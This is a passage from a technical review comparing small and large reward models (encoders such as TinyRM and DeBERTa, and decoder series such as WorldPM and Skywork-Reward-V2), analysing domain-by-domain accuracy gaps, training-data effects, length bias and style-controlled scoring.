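Results from decoders provide some indirect support. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the same preference data from backbones at different stages of development. One backbone was the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, and another was Tulu 3 8B SFT, the same model after fine-tuning on example responses. The reward model built on the fine-tuned backbone scored 5.7 points higher on Focus, the RewardBench 2 category closest to chat hard, and 3.3 points lower in mathematics. That looks much like TinyRM's gain of 5.1 points in chat. But safety also rose by 7.1 points, whereas TinyRM did well in safety without such tuning. With Qwen2.5-7B, using the finished assistant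 as the backbone instead of the pretrained model raised Focus by only 0.6 points and lowered safety by 3.3.

The OpenAssistant encoder is harder to reconcile with this explanation. It scored 82.8% in chat, four points above TinyRM's untuned specialist, yet its documentation, *Reward model trained from human feedback*, lists only preference data for training. Evidently, an encoder of this size can reach that level without separate conversational tuning.

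Pan's other explanation is a shortage of good public preference data for conversations. Poor quality is a more plausible problem than too few pairs, because the chat specialists had more than three times as many pairs as the reasoning specialists. The OpenAssistant encoder, which trained on Anthropic's conversations, predicted the preferred reply in only 69.3% of the held-out pairs from that source, so the labels are either noisy or difficult for such models to learn from. Pan did not vary the amount or quality of the chat data.

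The number of frozen layers may also have mattered. Training could change only the top two layers of the 400M chat specialist, compared with 16 in the reasoning specialist and 21 in the safety specialist. The search presumably found that this worked best for chat, but Pan leaves ablations, which are experiments that remove one component at a time, to future work. It is therefore unknown how much layer freezing, DoRA, the fill-in-the-blank format or any one dataset contributed.

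The OpenAssistant encoder has the opposite weakness to TinyRM. It does best in chat and scores below chance in reasoning. None of its four training sources is a collection of mathematics or code. The two encoders are about the same size, so size alone does not determine where a compact reward model is weak. The difference most likely comes from training data, although the two also differ in backbone and answer format.

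### One model for all domains

When Pan trained one 400M encoder on all the data together, its accuracy was 7.8 points lower than the specialists' in chat, 14.5 lower in reasoning and 10.1 lower in safety. The gaps to the 70-billion-parameter model grew to 18.7, 13.9 and 13.6 points. Even the 150M specialists beat the generalist in chat and reasoning, though not in safety.

Lack of data does not explain the drop, because every model made one pass through its training set and the generalist therefore saw each domain's pairs as often as the specialist did. Chat accuracy fell even though chat supplied 65% of the pairs. The network may have had too little capacity for three tasks, or a single set of training settings may have been a poor compromise, since the specialists' best learning rates differed by a factor of more than three.

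Part of the generalist's loss in reasoning may come from training without DoRA. Pan reports that DoRA clearly beat full training for reasoning but gives no figure. The 14.5-point drop therefore combines the effects of mixing domains and giving up DoRA. A fair test would require training either a reasoning specialist without DoRA or a generalist with it.

Mixing training data does not always hurt. Malik and colleagues found that reward models with 8-billion-parameter backbones scored higher on average when trained on two broad preference collections together than on either alone. However, the collections were not separate domains, and they did not test small encoders.

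Pan also tried to merge the finished specialists by averaging their weights, following a method that Ramé and colleagues had published in 2024. If W0 stands for ModernBERT's original weights, and each specialist has added its own change, the average is

W = W0 + (change for chat + change for reasoning + change for safety) / 3

Averaging applies each domain's change at a third of its original strength. This works well if the changes are similar or affect different parts of the network. If they conflict, the merged model can lose what every specialist had learned. The specialists here had learned different tasks, with different instructions and numbers of trainable layers. No average did well in all three domains, but Pan gives no scores, so we don't know whether the merged models failed everywhere or only in one domain.

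That leaves three separate models. Their "overall" score of 86.4% averages each specialist's result in its own domain, which assumes that the system knows the domain of every prompt. RewardBench supplies the domain, but a user's request may not fit just one. A request for a script to guess a neighbour's Wi-Fi password is both a coding task and a safety problem. A real system would need a classifier to choose the specialist. The classifier's mistakes would lower accuracy, and how much would depend on how badly each specialist does outside its own domain, which Pan did not measure. The generalist also had some help from an instruction that varied with the domain.

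A single model's overall score can also mislead. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 86.4% overall, the same as the specialists, but it scores 14 points higher in chat and about seven points lower in reasoning and safety.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

TinyRM was tested only on RewardBench, whose prompts and answers come from collections other than TinyRM's training sets. No one seems to have published its results on RewardBench 2, RM-Bench or another newer benchmark.

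EvalForge's *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*, a developer's account of a model with 184 million parameters, gives the most detailed RewardBench 2 results for a small encoder. EvalForge trained the model on 60,700 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by a language model. The model scored 70.3% on 1,987 held-out UltraFeedback pairs, compared with 60.1% for the OpenAssistant encoder, which had not been trained on UltraFeedback. On RewardBench 2, however, the OpenAssistant encoder scored higher than EvalForge's model.

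| Domain | OpenAssistant, 435M | EvalForge, 184M |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50.3% | 47.1% |
| Safety | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| Factuality | 38.5% | 28.8% |
| Precise instruction following | 26.9% | 23.1% |
| Focus | 27.7% | 15.8% |
| Ties | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| Average | 32.0 | 25.3 |

The developer ran the official test code on the smaller model, but the results are self-reported. EvalForge quotes the larger model's figures from the official leaderboard. Malik and colleagues do not include the larger model in their paper's tables, so its average of 32.0 is second-hand and unconfirmed.

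EvalForge places the smaller model at the random floor of 25%. That is slightly too harsh, because the average includes Ties, where chance is much lower. Without Ties, the averages are 30.1% and 36.0%.

RewardBench 2 also has a stricter format than the UltraFeedback test, so some drop from 70.3% was inevitable. For a rough conversion, suppose the right answer beats any one wrong answer with odds of 0.703 to 0.297, or about 2.37 to 1. In the Bradley–Terry model extended to four answers, it then beats three equally strong wrong answers at once with probability 2.37 / (2.37 + 3), or 44%. The small encoder exceeded 44% in mathematics but fell well short of it everywhere else, a difference that a single average conceals.

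In Focus, the model's score of 15.8% is more than four standard errors below chance. A model that merely lacked the knowledge to judge these answers would score about 25%, so this one must have preferred something that the wrong answers tended to have. EvalForge warns that UltraFeedback rewards long and elaborate answers, but does not test whether this caused the low score.

OpenAssistant's models show how much familiarity with a data source can matter. The page for its *reward-model-deberta-v3-base* lists three training sources, none of them from Anthropic, and that model scored 54.5% on Anthropic's conversations. An early version of the larger encoder scored 55.6%. The current version, whose page does list the Anthropic data, scored 69.3% with a backbone of the same size, while its accuracy on web answers and summaries changed by less than a point. Training on Anthropic's pairs probably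 taught the model to predict Anthropic's labels and little else. However, OpenAssistant describes all its models as trained on the same datasets, which makes this explanation less certain.

Changing the training data can affect a larger model just as much. With the same 8-billion-parameter model, Malik and colleagues obtained 71.3% in Focus after training on one preference collection and 93.7% after training on another. In Factuality, the first collection gave the higher score, 74.3% against 62.9%. A small encoder's low score in one domain is therefore poor evidence that its size is the cause, unless the larger model was trained on the same data. The results for the two DeBERTa models do not show how an encoder trained on TinyRM's data would score on RewardBench 2.

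As with LoRA, a poor learning rate can be mistaken for a lack of capacity. When EvalForge raised the rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005, accuracy on the familiar pairs fell to 51.0%.

### Long answers

The two DeBERTa encoders scored texts of up to 512 tokens, including the prompt. EvalForge found that at least one answer exceeded this limit in 39% of the UltraFeedback test pairs. The software cuts off the end of longer texts, which can remove the final result of a calculation or the faulty line of a program. If two solutions differ only after the cut, they get the same score.

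Allowing 1,024 tokens at test time raised accuracy only from 70.3% to 70.5%, a difference of four pairs. The missing text may still matter, because the model had never learned to use anything beyond the first 512 tokens. The developer's attempt to train a version with the longer limit crashed after eight and a half hours. Truncation seems unlikely to be the main reason for the poor results on RewardBench 2, since the model did best in mathematics, where a lost ending should matter a lot. Counting how many answers were cut in each domain would help settle this.

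ModernBERT's limit of 8,192 tokens makes the problem much rarer for TinyRM, even though two answers have to share the space.

### Encoders with narrower tasks

Most other recent encoder judges have a narrower task than TinyRM. *StyleRM v2* is a ModernBERT reward model for literary prose. It scores style and faithfulness separately, and uses the faithfulness score as a veto. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) trains a related encoder, Ettin, to judge only safety, using labels decided by a majority vote of seven existing judges.

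Other encoders receive a reference answer with the answer they score. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) trains PrefBERT, a 150-million-parameter ModernBERT model, to rate an answer's quality against the reference. The encoder in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) decides whether an answer is correct given the reference. The paper reports that it matched the best language-model judges tested, from two families with up to 32 billion parameters, and still performed well on tasks outside its training data.

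This contrasts sharply with the DeBERTa results on RewardBench 2. A reference may make the difference because the encoder then only has to check whether two texts agree, whereas a reward model without one needs knowledge or reasoning to identify a good answer. If so, small encoders fail on unfamiliar questions because they lack knowledge, not because they process the answers poorly. Nobody has shown this directly, since the models also differ in backbone and training data. A better test would be to train one encoder on the same answers with and without references.

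Researchers still use the older OpenAssistant encoder without references. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) uses it to steer a language model towards helpful and harmless answers, a task close to what the encoder learned from Anthropic's data. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) uses it as a deliberately weak reward model and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model as the strong one.

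## How the loss from a smaller backbone differs by domain

Decoders come in a much wider range of sizes than encoders, which makes it easier to see how size affects performance in each domain. Two teams have each trained reward models of several sizes, using the same preference data for every size. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5 backbones with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues trained Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

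### Learning from forum votes

Wang and colleagues collected about 15 million preference pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites whose users vote answers up or down. Both answers in a pair reply to the same question, and the chosen one has more net votes. They trained each model for one pass over the pairs, using the same learning rate and batch size for all model sizes, and tracked the loss on twelve separate test sets during training.

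On tests with deliberately flawed answers, such as replies that drift off topic or contain a planted error, the loss fell by roughly the same proportion each time the forum training data doubled, at all three model sizes (1.5B, 7B and 72B). On six tests with checkable answers, covering knowledge, mathematics, code and instruction following, the 72B model improved on all six and the 1.5B model on none. The 7B model improved slightly on short Python programs and instruction following, but its loss rose on graduate-level science and a harder code test. On tests of human or GPT-4 preferences, more data did not help at any size, and the 7B and 72B models ended with similar losses.

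The loss can rise without accuracy falling, because it also depends on the margin between the two scores in each pair. Suppose a model ranks 60% of pairs correctly and every pair has a margin of 0.2, right or wrong. Its average loss is 0.68. If every margin grows to 1, accuracy is still 60% but the loss rises to 0.71, which is worse than the 0.69 of a model that scores every answer the same. Some of the failures on the harder tests may therefore be due to overconfidence.

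A backbone of this size can judge correctness to some extent. The 0.6B Skywork model scored 68.3% on PPE's correctness pairs, which include four of the six tests on which the 1.5B model failed to improve. It had a newer backbone, Qwen3, and learned from pairs that people and language models had checked. The 1.5B model was trained on forum votes and did not learn to judge correctness from them.

### The same backbones on ordinary preference data

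Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7B and 72B backbones, without forum training, on three public preference collections: HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (about 100,000) and RLHFlow (about 800,000). This is close to a matched comparison, although the team tested different learning rates only at 7B and reports one result per setting. The table gives accuracy after training on RLHFlow, and the domain gap in percentage points for each collection. The team adjusted all scores for differences in length and formatting between the answers.

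| Domain and test | 7B, RLHFlow | 72B, RLHFlow | Gap, RLHFlow | Gap, UltraFeedback | Gap, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: MMLU-Pro (PPE) | 68.0% | 79.0% | 11.1 | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Knowledge: GPQA (PPE) | 57.3% | 62.5% | 5.2 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Mathematics: RM-Bench | 76.6% | 87.8% | 11.3 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Mathematics: MATH (PPE) | 79.0% | 79.4% | 0.4 | 1.0 | −1.1 |
| Code: RM-Bench | 65.4% | 72.2% | 6.8 | 8.1 | 3.1 |
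| Code: MBPP-Plus (PPE) | 75.1% | 82.3% | 7.2 | 5.3 | −1.7 |
| Instruction following: IFEval (PPE) | 62.1% | 64.3% | 2.2 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Chat: human preference (PPE) | 66.2% | 68.1% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Chat: helpfulness (RMB) | 78.7% | 79.3% | 0.6 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Chat: chat hard (RewardBench) | 81.5% | 84.2% | 2.7 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| Chat: factual errors (RM-Bench) | 82.2% | 85.7% | 3.5 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
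| Safety: harmlessness (RMB) | 62.9% | 60.5% | −2.4 | −0.2 | −3.3 |
| Safety: RewardBench | 90.9% | 92.1% | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The gap depends on both the domain and the training data. Averaged over the seven tests in knowledge, mathematics, code and instruction following, it is 1.5 points after training on HelpSteer2, 4.1 after UltraFeedback and 6.3 after RLHFlow. These datasets differ in content as well as size, so we cannot be sure that size is the reason. But a team that compares two backbones on a few thousand pairs may well find a small gap that would grow with more training.

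### The Skywork series

Liu and colleagues trained all their models on the same 26 million pairs and used one learning rate and batch size for the final runs. The last column below shows an earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters, built on Google's Gemma 2.

| Benchmark | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Earlier Skywork, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 85.2 | 90.3 | 93.4 | 93.7 | 94.3 |
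| RewardBench 2 | 61.3 | 68.3 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 75.3 |
| PPE human preference | 65.3 | 67.6 | 69.5 | 70.6 | 63.6 |
| PPE correctness | 68.3 | 70.5 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 61.9 |
| RMB | 74.5 | 78.1 | 80.6 | 81.2 | 69.4 |
| RM-Bench | 74.4 | 78.7 | 81.6 | 82.6 | 67.6 |
| JudgeBench | 67.6 | 72.9 | 69.5 | 73.4 | 66.5 |

Accuracy rises on all seven benchmarks as the backbone grows from 0.6B to 8B parameters, with gains ranging from 5.3 points on PPE human preference to 16.9 on RewardBench 2. Most of the gain comes before 4B, and going from 4B to 8B adds only 1.5 points on average.

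Backbone family matters almost as much as these differences in size. A Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Llama 3.1 8B averages 85.8, 6.5 points more than the Qwen3 model of the same size, while going from 0.6B to 8B within Qwen3 adds 8.4. The team's Gemma 3 models scored 76.3 at 1B and 77.1 at 4B, so quadrupling the size added only 0.8 points. A domain gap measured in one family therefore predicts the gap in another poorly, as RewardBench 2's domains also show.

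| Domain | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Earlier Skywork, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 58.2 | 65.8 | 77.3 | 79.8 | 60.9 | 76.2 | 84.6 | 76.7 |
| Precise instruction following | 40.0 | 45.0 | 46.2 | 49.1 | 45.6 | 45.6 | 66.2 | 37.5 |
| Mathematics | 71.6 | 72.7 | 73.2 | 77.0 | 59.6 | 69.4 | 77.6 | 67.2 |
| Safety | 84.4 | 89.1 | 92.2 | 94.0 | 87.3 | 93.1 | 96.7 | 96.9 |
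| Focus | 79.4 | 88.5 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 96.0 | 98.4 | 91.7 |
| Ties | 34.0 | 48.7 | 67.4 | 72.9 | 43.1 | 67.7 | 81.2 | 81.8 |

The gap is largest in Ties for both families, at 38 to 39 points. Ties questions can be very easy, so missing knowledge is unlikely to be the main cause. A single right answer that scores below a wrong one counts against the whole question, so small inconsistencies in a model's scores greatly lower its result.

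More than 95% of the training pairs are in English. The series therefore says little about what a small backbone loses in other languages.

### Knowledge

To rank two answers to a factual question correctly, a reward model has to recall the fact or at least detect that one answer is implausible. It processes the text once and cannot look anything up. A smaller model can store fewer facts, and more training on answer comparisons will not supply the missing ones.

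The evidence fits this well. MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, is the only test in the first table whose gap exceeds six points with all three training collections. In RewardBench 2's factuality domain, the gap is 21.6 points between the 0.6B and 8B Qwen3 models and 23.7 between the 1B and 8B Llama models. The reward models that Malik and colleagues trained from Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 74.3% in factuality at 8B and 81.3% at 70B. Their main table does not list each model's training data, so these two models may have been trained on different data.

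The gap on GPQA, the test of graduate-level science, is only 5.2 points after training on RLHFlow, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the pattern, because the 72B model scores just 12.5 points above chance. The 7B model has a similar share of the larger model's advantage over chance on both GPQA (59%) and MMLU-Pro (62%), even though the gap in points is twice as large on MMLU-Pro. A small gap on a very hard test can mean that the larger model is also close to guessing.

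### Mathematics

To judge a solution to a mathematics problem, a reward model has to follow the steps and find the one that fails, or work out the result itself. Like recalling facts, this should favour large backbones, and the 11.3-point gap on RM-Bench seems to support this strongly. On PPE's mathematics pairs, however, the same two models are only 0.4 points apart. Both benchmarks take their problems from the MATH collection, but they use different answers and pair them differently.

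The RM-Bench mathematics gap also depends on the training data. After training on HelpSteer2, the 7B model scored 70.7% and the 72B model 72.8%. Replacing HelpSteer2 with RLHFlow, a larger collection, raised the 7B model by 5.9 points and the 72B model by 15.0. The gap widened to 11.2 points because the larger backbone learned much more from the added data. Training on forum votes first and then on RLHFlow brought the 7B model to 80.4% and the 72B model to 86.2%, which narrowed the gap to 5.8 points. RM-Bench has 529 mathematics prompts, so the choice of items is unlikely to explain an 11-point difference, but that difference was measured on one test with one training recipe.

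In mathematics, the Skywork series loses 5.4 points between the 8B and 0.6B Qwen3 backbones, and 18.0 points between the 8B and 1B Llama backbones. RewardBench 2 has only 183 mathematics prompts, so the Qwen3 figure could be mostly noise. The 0.6B Qwen3 model scored 71.6%, slightly above the 69.9% of Malik and colleagues' 70B Llama-based model. Their own reward models built on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct also beat their 70B Llama-based ones in mathematics, and they point out that the Qwen models are good at mathematics themselves. A reward model seems to inherit this ability largely from its backbone. Developers who mainly need to judge mathematics may do better with a small backbone that is strong in mathematics than with a large general one.

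### Code

Judging a program requires tracing what it does on inputs the answer may not mention. A single wrong index or comparison can make a program fail even though it looks almost identical to a correct one.

After training on RLHFlow, the gap is about seven points on both code tests. After training on UltraFeedback, the gaps are 8.1 and 5.3 points. Because the two tests agree, this result is firmer than the one for mathematics, though RM-Bench has 228 code prompts, which leaves a standard error of about three points on each score. HelpSteer2 is again the exception, with gaps of 3.1 and −1.7 points. Neither model trained on it scored above 61% on RM-Bench's code pairs, so the 72B model judged code too poorly to lead by much.

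RewardBench 2 has no code domain. On JudgeBench's 42 coding pairs, accuracy rose from 59.5% at 0.6B to 73.8% at 8B. This is weak evidence that the smaller backbone also does worse on code, because the difference is only six pairs.

### Instruction following

Constraints that a program can check require hardly any knowledge of the world. The reward model has to find each one in the prompt and check the whole answer against it, sometimes by counting words or letters. Such checks may be difficult for networks of any size that read tokens instead of letters.

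In precise instruction following, the gaps between smaller and larger models are small because the larger models are also weak. On IFEval, which tests this skill, the 72B model scored 64.3% after training on RLHFlow and the 7B model 62.1%. In the corresponding domain of RewardBench 2, the Qwen3 models' scores rise slowly with size, from 40.0% to 49.1%, with a standard error of about four points because there are only 160 prompts. The earlier 27B Skywork model scored 37.5%. Malik and colleagues' 8B model scored higher than their 70B model, at 44.4% and 41.9%, a difference of four prompts.

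The Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B breaks the pattern, scoring 66.2% while the 1B and 3B Llama models both scored 45.6%. Liu and colleagues credit their data, but the smaller models trained on the same data without a comparable gain. Something about the 8B backbone, or how well the shared training settings suited it, must have contributed.

A larger reward model is probably the wrong remedy for constraints of this kind. Both benchmarks label their answers by running a program, and a developer could run the same program instead of the reward model.

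### Chat

"Chat" covers two abilities that backbone size affects differently. One is predicting which reply a person will prefer, which requires weighing tone, length and usefulness as an unknown reader would. The other is rejecting a flawed reply, which requires detecting that a fluent answer misses the question or gets a fact wrong.

After training on RLHFlow, the gap between the 7B and 72B models in predicting preferences is 2.0 points on Chatbot Arena votes and 0.6 points on RMB's helpfulness pairs. The labels may leave little room for improvement. Both models agreed with RMB's GPT-4 labels on about 79% of the pairs, while human annotators agreed with them on 75.4% of a sample. A model above the human level is partly learning GPT-4's preferences, and a larger backbone has no obvious advantage in learning those.

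Smaller models do score lower on human preferences. On the same Chatbot Arena votes, the Skywork series rises steadily from 65.3% at 0.6B to 70.6% at 8B. This is consistent with the forum experiment, where adding more forum data did not help but the 1.5B model still differed clearly from the two larger ones. After adjusting for style, Wang and colleagues also found the 72B model ahead of the 7B on human preferences.

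Backbone size has a larger effect on rejecting flawed replies below 4B. In RewardBench 2's Focus domain, where three of the four answers respond to a slightly different request, accuracy rises from 79.4% at 0.6B to 96.6% at 4B and then stops rising. On the two flaw-detection tests in the first table, the gaps between 7B and 72B after RLHFlow are 2.7 and 3.5 points with the adjustment for style, and 8.1 and 20.2 points without it. The unadjusted 7B model scored only 57.0% on RM-Bench's chat pairs.

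Pan's encoders did worst in chat, where the published score combines ordinary chat and chat hard. The Skywork results suggest that the flawed replies in chat hard could account for a good part of that weakness, since a 600-million-parameter decoder also has trouble with them. Testing the encoders on each part separately would settle the question.

### Safety

On safety prompts, a reward model can score a harmful answer above a refusal, or score a refusal above a helpful answer when the request only sounds dangerous, such as "How do I kill a computer process?" Avoiding the second error takes more understanding, because the score has to depend on what the user is asking for rather than on the word "kill".

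RM-Bench tests the two cases separately. The published percentages are consistent with 157 harmless prompts, where the correct choice is to answer, and 284 harmful prompts, where the correct choice is to refuse. One phrase in the appendix by Wang and colleagues could be read as swapping the two subsets, but the subset names and the rest of the discussion support the description above. The table gives their adjusted scores, along with results for RMB's harmlessness pairs.

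| Training data | Harmless prompts, 7B | Harmless prompts, 72B | Harmful prompts, 7B | Harmful prompts, 72B | RMB harmlessness, 7B | RMB harmlessness, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 90.5% | 95.5% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 72.7% | 69.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 96.5% | 98.4% | 98.9% | 98.6% | 69.7% | 69.6% |
| RLHFlow | 93.0% | 98.4% | 98.6% | 96.8% | 62.9% | 60.5% |

After training on RLHFlow, the 7B model wrongly preferred a refusal on 7.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.6% for the 72B model. On harmful prompts the 72B model did worse, with an error rate of 3.2% compared with 1.4%. That difference is only five prompts, but the 72B model also did worse in the unadjusted scores, by 20 prompts. Averaging the two subsets gives the larger model a 1.8-point lead, which hides its worse performance on harmful prompts. The smaller model might have been the better choice for filtering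 out dangerous answers.

More training can also affect types of request differently. In the forum experiment, the loss on harmful requests fell and then levelled off, while the loss on harmless but alarming ones rose late in training. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models became more cautious because information about video game weapons, for instance, could apply to real ones, but they did not test this explanation.

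On RMB's harmlessness pairs, the choice of training data seems to matter more than size. Going from 7B to 72B lowers accuracy by 0.2 to 3.3 points, while at 7B, HelpSteer2 gives 72.7% and RLHFlow 62.9% after adjustment for style. Much of that almost ten-point difference comes from the adjustment, which minimises the loss and can lower accuracy as a result. Without it, HelpSteer2 gives 68.4% and RLHFlow 66.8%, a smaller difference than the 3.1 points by which RLHFlow's accuracy falls at 72B. The unadjusted scores for the two datasets still differ by 5.3 points at 72B.

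Other results also suggest that training data matters, and they don't rely on this adjustment. Liu and colleagues trained reward models in the same way on 39 public preference datasets. The model trained on a version of the RLHFlow collection with safety pairs scored 73.5% on RM-Bench overall, and the one trained on a version without them scored 64.4%. But training on safety pairs alone hurts performance. A model trained only on Anthropic's harmlessness and red-teaming comparisons scored 36.1% on RMB and 41.9% on human preference, where chance is 50%. It may have learned to prefer evasive replies everywhere.

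Size does help below 8B. The Qwen3 models rise from 84.4% to 94.0% in RewardBench 2's safety domain, and from 69.1% to 75.8% on RMB's harmlessness lists. The negative gaps above may arise because a backbone of about 7 billion parameters already has most of the ability these tests need, so the preferences in the training data determine the results above that size.

### Better data against a larger backbone

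The earlier Skywork model has 45 times as many parameters as the smallest new one, yet scores lower on five of the seven benchmarks. The domain gap is −6.4 points on PPE's correctness pairs, −6.8 on RM-Bench and −5.1 on RMB. On JudgeBench it is −1.1, which is too small to be meaningful with only 350 pairs. Someone who used these two models to test the effect of size would conclude that small backbones are better at judging correctness.

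On the remaining benchmarks, new data did not make up for the smaller model's size in some domains. On RewardBench 2, the 27B model leads by 18.5 points in factuality, 12.5 in safety, 12.3 in Focus and 47.8 in Ties. The small model is ahead only in mathematics, by eight prompts, and precise instruction following, by four.

Two Skywork models that share a backbone, Llama 3.1 8B, give a cleaner estimate of what the data contributed. The average over the seven benchmarks rose from 70.1 with the older data to 85.8 with the new. Within RewardBench 2, precise instruction following gained 23.7 points, mathematics 14.8 and factuality 14.7, while safety gained 3.4 and Focus 2.2, both having started above 93%. So better data can improve factuality at a fixed size, presumably by teaching the model to use knowledge that its backbone already has. But the 0.6B model, trained on the same new data, reached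 only 58.2% on factuality.

Some of the gain may be specific to the benchmarks. Liu and colleagues removed training examples whose text overlapped with benchmark prompts, which guards against memorised questions. But GPT-4o was one of the language models that labelled their pairs, and RMB's labels come from GPT-4, so the new models may partly have learned preferences similar to GPT-4's.

Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the initial training set did not improve the model, while about 290,000 checked pairs were enough for an 8B model to overtake the best earlier 70B one. In a smaller test, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, and filtering by human annotators raised it by 2.3. Wang and colleagues found that a 7B model trained on 800,000 pairs from Quora scored 60.9% on RM-Bench, while one trained on as many from StackExchange scored 72.5%. Filtering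 the Quora pairs with a 72B reward model raised the Quora-trained model's score to 74.4%, in effect passing the larger model's judgement to the smaller one through the data.

Giving both sizes better data does not necessarily shrink the gap. Forum training before HelpSteer2 raised the 72B model's average over the seven tests with checkable answers by 5.7 points, but the 7B model's by only 1.8. Before RLHFlow, it raised the 72B model's average by 0.9 points and the 7B model's by 1.7, which narrowed the gap slightly. The larger backbone gained more when the later training was short, and it seems to have learned from RLHFlow much of what the forum votes could teach it. Better data can make a small model outperform an older large one, but it less reliably helps the small model catch up with a large model trained on the same data.

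### Models that reason before they judge

All the models so far produce a score after one reading. A language model can instead write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which might let a small model make up for its limited ability. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to judge this way, on tasks constructed to have a known correct verdict. They report that the models learn to set out criteria, write their own reference answer and recheck whether each response is correct.

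Reasoning does not seem to remove the disadvantage of a small backbone, judging by the scores Liu and colleagues list for two Llama-based J1 models. On PPE's correctness pairs, the 8B judge reached 59.2% and the 70B judge 72.9%. This 13.7-point gap is more than twice the 6.0-point gap on human preference. The larger gap on correctness makes sense if the method depends on the judge's own reference answer, because a judge that solves the problem wrongly will compare both responses with a wrong solution. Sampling 32 verdicts and taking the majority raised the 8B judge's score by 2.7 points and the 70B judge's by 0.8, which left a gap of 11.8 points.

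On JudgeBench the scores are 42.0% and 60.0%. These figures probably follow the benchmark's two-order rule for judges, under which chance is about 25%, so the 8B score of 42.0% would be above chance. If errors in the two orders were independent, a judge would need to be right 65% of the time in each order to score 42%, and 77% to score 60%. The 18-point gap would then correspond to about 13 points when each pair is judged in only one order, close to the gap on PPE's correctness pairs.

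Reasoning also doesn't guarantee an advantage over a much smaller model that only outputs scores. The 0.6B Skywork model scores 68.3% on PPE's correctness pairs, nine points above the 8B judge. Their training data differ greatly, so the gap is better evidence about the Skywork data than about the value of reasoning. A matched comparison would train one small backbone on the same pairs with and without reasoning, and count the extra tokens the reasoning version writes for each verdict.

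## Reliance on length and formatting

Some of the accuracy that a small backbone loses may be due more to reliance on length and formatting than to weak knowledge or reasoning. In much preference data, the better answer also tends to be longer and to contain more headings, lists and bold text. A model can detect these features without understanding the subject, so it can learn them early in training and use them to predict many of the labels.

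Two reward models can give longer answers the same bonus, but length will decide more of the choices in the model that judges content less well. Suppose raters preferred the longer answer in 60% of the training pairs. For a model that could detect only which answer was longer, the Bradley–Terry loss would be lowest if the longer answer always scored higher by ln(0.60 / 0.40), or 0.41. The model would then choose the longer answer every time and be right 60% of the time. Now suppose a model with the same bonus can also judge content, and the shorter answer in one pair is better. If the model detects this clearly enough to add 2 points to the shorter answer's score, the shorter answer wins. If it detects only a hint worth 0.2 points, the longer answer still wins.

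### Length preference during training

Wang and colleagues measured this effect in their forum-trained models with the phi coefficient, which shows how closely two yes-or-no variables agree. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no relation and −1 for perfect disagreement. Take an invented set of 100 pairs:

| | First answer longer | Second answer longer |
|---|---|---|
| Model prefers first answer | 40 | 10 |
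| Model prefers second answer | 10 | 40 |

To get phi, multiply the two cells where choice and length agree, subtract the product of the other two, and divide by the square root of the product of all row and column totals:

φ = (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / sqrt(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 1,500 / 2,500 = 0.6

This model chose the longer answer in 80 of the 100 pairs. If raters had chosen the longer answer in only 60, the cells would be 30, 20, 20 and 30, and phi would be 0.2.

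On held-out forum pairs, the models' choices correlated with length and formatting more strongly than the users' votes did, though the correlations with formatting were weaker than those with length. The models' correlations with both features tended to fall as the models grew from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and as they trained on more data. We would expect a model with limited information to show stronger correlations than the votes. For example, the choices of the length-only model described above have a phi of 1 with length, while the labels it learned from have a phi of 0.2.

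Accuracy during training shows the same thing. Very early on, the model was right in 82% of the pairs where the chosen answer was longer, but in only 57% of those where it was shorter. A model that used only length would have scored 100% and 0%, so this one had already learned something else as well. As training continued, accuracy stayed roughly level on the first group but rose slowly on the second, roughly with the logarithm of the number of pairs. A reward model trained on little data may therefore still depend heavily on length when training ends, whatever its size.

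Wang and colleagues also had their 7B and 72B models each pick the best of 256 answers to prompts from two chat benchmarks. The 72B model picked shorter answers on average, and the average length fell as training went on.

### Style control by regression

If a test's labels favour long answers, a model that relies less on length can lose accuracy on it. Style control is meant to remove this effect from a comparison. For each pair, Wang and colleagues took the difference between the two reward scores, D, and four differences in style: length in tokens and the numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. Each style difference is divided by the sum of the two values, so answers of 300 and 100 tokens differ by 200 / 400, or 0.5, before a final normalisation. The adjusted score difference is

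R = αD + β₁Z₁ + β₂Z₂ + β₃Z₃ + β₄Z₄

where Z₁ to Z₄ are the style differences. A logistic regression finds the weights α and β that best predict the labels. Suppose a reward model scores the 300-token answer 0.5 higher, the regression gives α = 1 and a length weight of −1.2, and the answers have the same formatting. Then R = 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the adjusted choice is the shorter answer. Every reward model gets the length and formatting weights that suit the test best, so none should gain an advantage merely because its own preference for style happens to match the labels.

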